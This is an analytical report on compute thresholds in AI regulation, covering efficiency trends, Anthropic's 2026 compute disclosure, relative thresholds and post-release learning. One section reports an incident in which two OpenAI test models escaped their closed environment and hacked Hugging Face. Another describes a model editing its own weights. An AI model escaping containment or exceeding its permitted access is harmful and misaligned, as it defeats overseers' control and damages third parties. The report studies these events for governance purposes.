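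At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) studied a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The contest rules fix the model's size and the data. The paper found an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold after adding an estimate for better data.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent figure, about 2.5-fold a year with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, by pooling four earlier estimates. It gives half the weight to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which infers the efficiency of running models from falling prices. That suited Tadepalli's purpose, but a compute threshold depends on the efficiency of training. The other three estimates are for training and average about 2-fold a year, and one of them covers image recognition.

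| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach | One small model, fixed data | 1.6× | 59 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 37 months |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 30 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 28 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many tests, no distilled models | 6× | 15 months |
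| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, with post-training | 10× | 12 months |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 60× | 7 months |

The low estimates mostly cover improvements to the learning algorithm, while the high ones cover everything that helps a model trained with little compute do well on tests, including better data, post-training and sometimes distillation. The broader measure is more relevant to the scope gap, because a start-up like Larch can use all of these. But it is less reliable, because it rests on few models and on tests that developers try hard to do well on. Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he suggests that his answer could vary from day to day. A factor between 2.5 and 10 a year seems a reasonable working range.

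If the compute needed falls 2.5-fold a year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, the year the European threshold dates from, would take about 6 × 10²³ three years later. If it falls 10-fold a year, the same ability would take 10²², which is below even the lower European threshold. To keep covering models with the same abilities, the Commission would have to lower the threshold every year by whatever the true factor is. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that as less compute is needed, training can move to small computing clusters that no government monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, compute-based rules would probably stop working altogether.

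The rate of efficiency progress could also change. Tadepalli simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress speed up by itself, without more chips. The conditions for this held in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to expect less of a speedup. If the best algorithms work well only in large training runs, even a sudden, large improvement in algorithms won't help much until developers have the compute to use them.

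### Why the largest developers stay ahead

Falling compute requirements help both small and large developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects. The *access effect* is that reaching a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. Training a model to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance over time, so a company that could already afford the best model can now afford a better one.

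If methods become ten times as efficient and both companies can use them, Larch, with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, can train a model somewhat better than the one the large company trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵. But the large company's effective compute also grows tenfold, so it still has eight times as much as Larch.

In practice the gap tends to widen, because the leaders also keep spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If methods also improve 2.5-fold a year, the leaders' effective compute grows 12.5-fold. The effective compute of a developer with a fixed budget grows only 2.5-fold, so it takes a year to make the gains that the leaders make in about four months. Even if methods improve 10-fold a year, the developer's yearly gains equal only about seven months of the leaders' gains.

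There is some evidence that developers have been getting more capability from less training. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold across the models it covers, while shared improvements in method contributed a factor of 7.5. Technical progress mattered most below the frontier, where developers built smaller models with abilities that had once needed much larger ones.

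If new dangers appear first in the most expensive models, a threshold set near the frontier will cover the first models that have them. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time". Governments can use that time to prepare for cheaper models with the same dangerous abilities. The large developers can help, for instance by using their better models to find and fix software vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models.

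The argument is weaker for some dangers than for others. In biology, attack may be so much easier than defense that giving responsible people a better model does little to offset a terrorist's use of a worse one. Performance on a dangerous task can also reach a ceiling. For example, once a model can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, a better model adds little to that danger.

The argument also assumes that everyone gets improved training methods, or that the leaders get them first. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. At that extreme, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP at one company would match a run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at another. If the more efficient company were small and kept its methods secret, a new ability could appear first in a model below the threshold.

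### The human brain

The human brain is the most extreme example of efficient learning. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match it. One of his methods was to count the signals passing through synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal about once a second or less. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software.

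A person in their early thirties has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. If their brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it has performed about 10²⁴ FLOP so far. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the chips for that much computation would cost about $700,000. The estimate is highly uncertain, and at the top of Carlsmith's range the total would be 10²⁶ FLOP.

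If the central estimate is about right, no law of nature prevents a system from learning to do science, run a company or plan a war with less compute than any frontier threshold specifies. Such a system would not need to resemble a current language model, which stores far more facts than any person knows and was trained on thousands of times as much text as any person has read.

Babies don't start from random weights, so comparing AI training with a human lifetime of learning leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. Ajeya Cotra, who used brain comparisons to forecast AI in 2020, estimated that evolution involved about 10⁴¹ FLOP of computation. This doesn't make a threshold much more useful, because the European count leaves out the research behind a training method, and evolution's contribution looks more like that research than like a training run.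 If somebody found a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, the law would count only the computation equivalent to a lifetime of learning.

The objection is stronger as a point about timing, because finding such an algorithm may take a lot of searching. Having enough compute clearly doesn't guarantee finding one. Developers passed 10²⁴ FLOP years ago, and Bengio and colleagues think the largest training runs have now exceeded 10²⁶, yet none of these runs has produced a system that learns from as little experience as a child does. We can't tell from the brain comparison when someone will work out how to build one. Such estimates pin down dates only loosely. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was originally around 2050, and according to Epoch AI it has since moved to the 2030s. Her estimate of algorithmic progress had probably been too low.

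Byrnes is among those who take the possibility most seriously. He expects a new kind of AI to replace language models, one that learns more like the brain does. It would not depend on huge collections of human text, and it would need very little compute to get from random weights to human-level ability. Researchers could then run experiments quickly and cheaply. He made this case in an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom*, whose first part is subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement".

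Byrnes also expects the change to be sudden, based on the history of language models. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10, apart from the Transformer itself and the 2022 correction. He infers that once researchers find an approach that works, they soon get close to the best it can do. A brain-like algorithm would therefore go quickly from barely working to highly efficient, giving regulators little warning. He admits that one case study is not strong evidence.

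The opposing view, which he has debated with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others, is that any new approach leaves room for many improvements that take thousands of person-years to find. In that case, the first brain-like systems would use compute inefficiently. They would probably need large training runs, which only large companies can afford, and would cross the thresholds long before anyone could build such a system in a basement.

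Gundlach and colleagues' work offers some support for this view. The most important improvements they studied looked modest at small scale, so a group with little compute might have overlooked them. Ho asks more bluntly why, if methods that greatly improve ability without more compute were easy to find, nobody has found them already. He doesn't rule out such methods, especially if AI systems take over the research.

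Byrnes could answer that both points come from experience with language models, and that he is predicting a different kind of system. That also makes his scenario hard to test in advance. If he is right, Pilz and colleagues' argument fails in the case that matters most, because a small group could reach a dangerous new ability before any large developer did. The developer of a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would probably have only the basic duties in the EU and none in California.

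## How well compute thresholds pick out powerful models

A powerful model can stay below a frontier threshold without any brain-like breakthrough. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. California, New York and, under a newer law, Illinois apply their frontier rules only to models trained with more than that amount of compute.

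### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article about how AI companies might limit the pace of their own progress. He said that rapid progress in algorithms has made training compute a poor guide to what a model can do, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

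Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said much the same on X that day. According to a summary of his post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that people outside Anthropic generally overestimate how much computation it uses, and that some of the models took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. AI companies usually keep these figures secret, and he conceded that publishing them would put Anthropic at some disadvantage to its competitors.

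McCandlish clarified on X that the totals include post-training, such as reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. California also counts post-training. The totals may still leave out the computation that generated synthetic data. The European rules would count part of that computation, while California's wording leaves open whether it counts.

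Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders have had to guess which ones are exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the LessWrong post, pointed out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He thinks several versions of Opus 4 used less. If he is right, a 10²⁶ threshold still covers Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, but misses models that were near the frontier when they came out.

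Nesov earlier guessed that the first training run for the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If those models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, his guess was more than three times the true figure. A regulator who relied on outside estimates could easily make the same mistake.

Kaplan also thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

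That would widen the current gap in scope. California's law applies to "frontier developers", and a company becomes one by training, or starting to train, a single model above 10²⁶ operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The company's smaller models still don't count as frontier models. A new company that followed the path Kaplan describes would never become a frontier developer, however much money it made.

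This doesn't mean that a start-up like Larch could now build a frontier model. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic found its efficient methods with a very large research budget, most of which isn't counted in the total for any one model. So far, the disclosure is evidence that thresholds miss some models from large, well-known companies, which regulators can find in other ways.

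### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had already left a serious incident outside the rules. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that none of this triggered California's law and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

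It isn't clear that compute was the main reason the law didn't cover the hack. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The state could equally have meant a threshold for compute or one for harm. Under the statute, a loss of control over a frontier model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a hacked website normally causes neither.

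OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for attempts to get past another company's security. A lower compute threshold would not have done this. California's government has since recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

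### The proposal to lower the American threshold

When Anthropic supported California's law in 2025, it described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish favors the lower threshold mainly because the higher one can miss capable models. He also expects AI systems to do more of the research into better algorithms, so capabilities could improve faster even if training runs stayed the same size. He wants rules to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, rather than rely on the lower threshold alone.

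David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would impose costs that established companies could absorb more easily than smaller firms and independent developers. He also said the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used for leading frontier models, so it would cover much weaker systems, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

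Anthropic's disclosure four days later undercuts the second argument. If models that pushed the frontier used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, then 10²⁵ is within a factor of ten of the compute they used. Sacks may be right about the very largest runs, but smaller runs also produce highly capable models.

Sacks's argument about cost depends on who has to comply. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10²⁵-operation training run at about $7 million, so a compute threshold alone would cover some small companies. But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers, and California already reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A similar revenue test would exempt most of the firms Sacks is worried about. It would still cover a large retailer that trained a mediocre model, but such a company could afford the paperwork.

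McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more capable models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. That is plausible, but it only partly answers Sacks's suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals, because a rich company can find the rules easier to bear than its rivals do even if it has more models in scope.

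The size of the burden depends on what the threshold triggers. On the same day as Sacks's remarks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined federal legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test them, and give evaluators a place inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

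These duties are far more demanding than producing a transparency report, and Sacks's objection would be much stronger if a 10²⁵ threshold triggered all of them. Compute also isn't enough to determine when the waiting period should apply because, according to Kaplan, a much stronger model might take no more computation to train than its predecessor. Somebody would have to test what the new model can do.

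### The case for a crude filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this, because Heim and Koessler propose compute only as an initial filter, not as a measure of risk. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, takes the same position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. (Lennart Heim is an author of both papers, so they aren't independent endorsements.)

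A filter like this can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a dangerous model below the threshold, and a false alarm is a harmless one above it. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, and ten of them could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Regulators consider two thresholds:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | 12 | 40 |
| Dangerous models covered | 6 | 9 |
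| Misses | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | 6 | 31 |

The lower threshold covers 28 more models, three of them dangerous. If the first check on each model costs $500,000, the extra checks cost $14 million, which seems cheap for finding three models that could help someone make biological weapons. If every covered model instead has to meet requirements costing $10 million, the extra cost is $280 million, most of it spent on harmless models. So it makes little sense to argue about where to set the threshold without also saying what happens to a model that exceeds it.

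Regulators can also correct one of the two mistakes more easily than the other. They can clear a harmless model that the threshold picked out once it has been tested, but testing can't identify a dangerous model that nobody submits. This favors a fairly low threshold, with light duties at first and heavier ones only for models that score worryingly high on the tests.

The EU's compute threshold is lower than California's and developers can contest it, but the EU's full duties apply from the start. California uses a strict cut-off. Its duties are light, so they put little burden on developers whose models cross the threshold without being powerful, but the state can't extend those duties to a powerful model that falls below it.

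Regulators could use capability or revenue as a first filter instead of compute. Capability tests are more direct, but somebody has to decide which models to test. A revenue test would easily identify large companies but miss a small one with a remarkable model. Only compute lets regulators identify in advance which training runs to watch, so they seem unlikely to give it up entirely. The case for compute thresholds would weaken, though, if they started to miss the best models in the world.

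### Hooker's criticism

The best-known case against thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. She concluded that thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models regularly overtake larger ones as developers improve their data and training methods. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. It did worse on standard tests than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which came out a year later with 8 billion parameters.

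The two models differ less in compute than in size, because Meta trained the smaller one on much more text. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama, a ratio of about five. Still, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered the worse model and missed the better one.

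She also argued that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Developers can forecast a model's average error quite well, but not whether it will be able to plan a cyberattack, so there was no scientific reason to expect danger to begin at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler could reply that a filter doesn't need a natural boundary, any more than a speed limit does, but legislators would still have little scientific basis for choosing one number over another.

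Several of Hooker's concerns look stronger now than they did in 2024. Reasoning models showed how much developers can gain after pre-training. For example, Radar Digital reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training result. Anthropic's disclosure supports her concerns even more strongly because the company builds frontier models and has supported laws with compute thresholds.

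The history of the 10²⁶ threshold also fits her argument. The Biden administration adopted it in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, according to the think tank Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). By the end of 2026, models could advance the frontier without reaching the threshold, so it was a good filter for two years at most.

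But she was criticizing thresholds as a way to reduce risk, while their defenders recommended them for deciding which models to examine. The evidence since 2024 mostly shows that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is too high. Frontier models still take far more compute than ordinary ones, and the developers with the most compute still lead, so the evidence doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Nesov guesses that even with the newest methods, matching the first version of Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP. If that's roughly right, a 10²⁵ threshold would cover such models for some time.

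Lawmakers have kept using the threshold she criticized. California, New York and Illinois all adopted 10²⁶ after her paper appeared, and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives uses it too.

### More models above the threshold

Bigger budgets push more models above a compute threshold, even as better methods allow capable models to be trained below it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models from 12 developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028.

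The same thing is happening at 10²⁶, a few years later. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These figures are uncertain because outsiders have to estimate the compute of most models. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some estimates are too high, so the actual number of models above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026 may be lower than the public counts.

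A fixed threshold will almost certainly cover more models over time, though. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be a fifth of the largest run in a year and 1/125 of it in three years, when dozens of companies may be able to cross it. The Center argues that this makes developers pay for audits and risk reports on models that are far from posing a catastrophic risk. It also worries that rules meant for exceptional models will lose their focus.

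Whether all these extra models are false alarms depends on what the rule is for. A threshold that covers 200 models is too broad if the aim is to watch the few at the frontier. But if the rule is meant to find models that could help someone kill thousands of people, the count alone is weak evidence that the threshold is too broad, because a model can be far behind the frontier of its day and still be dangerous.

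As training budgets grow and methods improve, a fixed compute threshold can cover more models that are harmless and miss more that are dangerous. In 2028, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might cover a hundred large but harmless models, such as badly trained ones or ones for narrow commercial uses, and still miss a model trained with less compute that is as dangerous as the most capable models of 2026.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

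A relative threshold depends on what other developers are doing. In the simplest version, a rule covers any model whose training compute C satisfies

C ≥ C_max / k

where C_max is the compute of the largest training run so far and k is a fixed number, such as 10. If the largest run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the rule would cover every model above 5 × 10²⁵. Hooker suggested a related approach, in which the threshold covers a fixed share of the models with the most compute.

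A threshold set relative to the largest training run to date deals well with the growing number of models. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at one-tenth of that run's compute would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number. The threshold would also rise without a new law each time, and developers well behind the leaders would drop out of scope.

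A compute threshold does not catch powerful models trained efficiently enough to stay below it, and it misses more of them over time. Suppose the largest training run grows fivefold a year and a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP at first. Better methods then divide this amount by 2.5 each year, the low end of the working range for algorithmic progress.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
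| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ |
| Relative threshold, k = 10 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |
| Fixed threshold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute needed for the ability | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

At first, the fixed and relative thresholds both cover any model with a given ability. Two years later, a developer can reach that ability with about a third of the compute set by the fixed threshold, or about 1/78 of that set by the relative one. A relative threshold is reasonable for new dangers, which probably appear first in the leading models, but it's a bad choice for known dangers that take less compute to produce every year.

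A developer also can't calculate C_max if its competitors keep their figures secret, so a regulator would have to collect them and publish a number. If the regulator used outside estimates instead, it might set the threshold too high. For example, if it used Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for the leading models, with k = 10, the threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be below it.

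A single unusually large training run could also change other companies' obligations. If a company used 10²⁸ FLOP on a model that turned out badly, the threshold would jump to 10²⁷ FLOP, and better models from other companies would fall out of scope. A regulator could avoid this by using the average of, say, the five largest runs, or by limiting how far the threshold can rise in a year.

Another possibility is to lower the threshold each year as methods become more efficient. This would suit known dangers better, but estimates of the yearly improvement run from 1.6-fold to 60-fold. After three years, a threshold of 10²⁵ would fall to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ at the slowest rate and about 5 × 10¹⁹ at the fastest, which is low enough to cover many student projects.

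A rule could also combine a relative threshold for new dangers with a fixed, lower one for known dangers, and attach different duties to each. A company near the frontier might have to look for abilities nobody has seen before, while one above the fixed threshold might only have to run standard tests for known ones. Such a rule would still miss a model like Larch's if it was efficient enough. The Center for Data Innovation would go further and have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly.

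California's Department of Technology has to take a position on this when it next reviews the law's definitions. The review is meant to keep the law focused on developers "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a relative standard. The department could cite Anthropic's disclosure to justify a lower threshold, since 10²⁶ now misses some models at the frontier. But a threshold of 10²⁵ would also cover many models that aren't at the frontier, and the statute has no procedure for exempting them.

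## How AI systems learn after release

An AI system can change after testers have examined it, and no compute threshold, fixed or moving, closes this timing gap. How much the gap matters depends on how systems learn after release and how much they improve as a result. Most commercial systems already learn a little, in the sense that earlier events affect their later answers, but nearly all of them do so without changing their weights.

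Pacchiardi and colleagues sort the mechanisms into three levels. A system can learn from the text of its current session, from notes that it keeps between sessions, or through changes to its weights. Their classification leaves out new versions that a developer releases and fine-tuning that a user orders once, because neither happens automatically as the system gains experience.

They describe all three levels with the same notation. z(s, t) is the system's internal state after turn t of session s, where a turn is one message and its reply. The state includes anything inside the system that can affect the next answer, such as the conversation so far, saved notes and the weights. After each turn, the system updates z using the message, its own answer and any feedback, such as an error report. When it receives a new input x, it draws its answer from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), which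 depends on both the state and the input. In a frozen system, z keeps its starting value z(0, 0). In a system that learns, the distribution of answers to the same question may change between Monday and Friday, and it may differ between two people who ask at the same moment.

| | What changes | How long it lasts | Who shares it | Adds to training compute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning within a session | Text in the context window | Until the session ends | Usually one user | No |
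| Stored memory | Notes and files | Until someone deletes them | One user, a team or everyone | No |
| Weight updating | The weights, or a small add-on to them | Until a later update changes them | One user or everyone | Yes, but often very little |

### Learning within a session

A language model generates each word from the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at once. The software running the model adds every message, answer and tool result to this window. Suppose an agent asks a database for items under $50, gets a strange result, and discovers that the database stores prices in cents. The agent's next query uses cents because the discovery is now in the context window, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

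Researchers call this in-context learning. OpenAI first demonstrated it in a large language model with GPT-3 in 2020, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. Several models now have context windows of one or two million tokens (two million is about 25 novels). When the session ends, the product clears the window and the system returns to its starting state.

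### Learning through a stored memory

A product with stored memory saves useful information as text during a session or just after it, such as the fact that a certain database records prices in cents. When a later question looks related, software searches the saved text and adds the best matches to the context window.

In a chatbot, a memory usually belongs to one user, but a company can share one set of memories among a team or all its customers. Agent skills are especially easy to share. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when it needs to do a particular kind of job. If one agent works out how to file a company's tax returns and saves the method as a skill, a thousand copies of the agent can use it the same day.

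Writing, searching and reading notes are all inference, so they don't add to training compute. An agent could therefore build up a large library of methods over several years while its official compute total stayed the same.

### Learning by changing the weights

Test-time training is the simplest way to update a model's weights while it is in use. The model gets a new problem with a few worked examples. Software turns the examples into a small set of practice problems, for instance by rotating or reflecting a puzzle made of colored squares. It briefly trains the model on these, and the model then attempts the real problem. To reduce the compute needed, researchers often train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones, which stay unchanged. Most versions discard the adapter after the problem, so the model doesn't retain what it learned. Others keep the adapter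 and continue training it on later inputs, and only these meet Pacchiardi's definition of learning through the weights.

A model can also write its own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on those notes, then ask the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the copy does well, the model gets a reward, so over many rounds it learns which kinds of notes are best to learn from. Copies fine-tuned on the passages answered 33.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.0% for copies fine-tuned on the model's own notes. Notes written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 helped less than the model's own.

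The same researchers tried SEAL on colored-square puzzles, using a model with one billion parameters. The model chose how to generate practice problems and how long to train on them. Given only the worked examples, it solved none of the eight test puzzles. With weight updates, it succeeded in 20% of attempts before it learned to choose good settings and in 72.5% afterwards. These percentages come from only 40 attempts, and the researchers picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training.

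Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, builds the updates into the network's design. Hope, the model Google built to test the idea, has blocks of weights that update at different speeds. Fast blocks take in new information immediately, and slow ones keep older knowledge. In one experiment, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model lost much of the first language when it started on the second, while a version with three speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned only one.

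### Catastrophic forgetting

The language experiment tested for catastrophic forgetting, the main obstacle to updating a system's weights while it is in use. A neural network's abilities are spread across its weights, so some of the weights that help it write French may also help it write code. Training on new examples adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those examples, and nothing in the calculation protects older abilities unless the developer also includes old examples. Researchers first saw the problem in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

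Mixing old examples into the training data reduces forgetting, but every update then takes more compute. LoRA adapters leave the original weights unchanged, but they are too small for large changes in skill. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Hope is also tiny by current standards, with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

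AI systems that keep learning also need to replace facts that go out of date. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that methods based on distillation built up knowledge steadily but were poor at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best, but it was sensitive to unreliable rewards.

### How much compute the updates use

Training a model with 9 billion parameters on a million tokens of one user's work takes 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the formula 6 × P × D. That is less than a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If a company did this separately for a million users, it would use 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, but each user's copy would add only 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to the original training. Private copies are practical because a LoRA adapter takes up no more storage than a short phone video.

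A model's weights can also change without training in the usual sense. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an experiment in which researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model found an internal pattern that distinguished the answers it had finished from those that ran out of tokens, and weakened it. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. The formula 6 × P × D gives zero for this edit because no tokens went through a training step. The European Commission's general principle is that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities counts, which might still include the compute used to find the edit.

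### What companies have deployed

By late 2026, memory features are standard in the leading chatbots, and coding agents routinely load files of notes and skills. Products that update their weights from use are much rarer. The clearest example is the Tab model in Cursor, an AI code editor. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor trains its Tab model on users' reactions to its suggestions. In a simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the user has a probability p of accepting, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making suggestions only when p is above 25%. Cursor releases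 the updated weights, collects new reactions and trains again, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor has also done this with Composer, an agent for larger programming jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result before releasing it. Customers share the same weights, so what the model learns from one affects the others. This is a borderline case under Pacchiardi's definition, because the model learns from experience but the company decides whether to release each version.

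The compute used for frequent updates to shared weights can add up. Suppose a model uses 30 billion parameters for each token and trains on 5 billion tokens per cycle. Each cycle takes 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a year of five-hour cycles takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the EU threshold. A model that started just below the threshold could cross it this way, but its total compute would be a poor measure of what it had learned.

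Composer is probably the closest product on the market to a general-purpose model whose weights change in use. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* rates Composer 2.5 close to GPT-5.5 at coding, at a much lower cost. Cursor credits the improvement over the previous version to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods, so it isn't clear how much of it came from customers' reactions.

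SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, had bought Cursor by July 2026 and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A frontier developer therefore owns a working system for updating weights from use, but the purchase doesn't show that it uses the system on Grok. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) reported in March that Elon Musk had promised weekly upgrades to an earlier model, but each upgrade could be a new version that engineers trained on data they chose.

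Radical Ventures, which has invested in the AI company Writer, says that Writer's models periodically update their weights with what they have learned. An investor's claim is weak evidence, but this one is plausible for a business product with a narrow range of tasks.

Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as a human brain does. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues still listed continual learning among possible future developments. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that a leading laboratory had released such a model. Some insiders had expected faster progress. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

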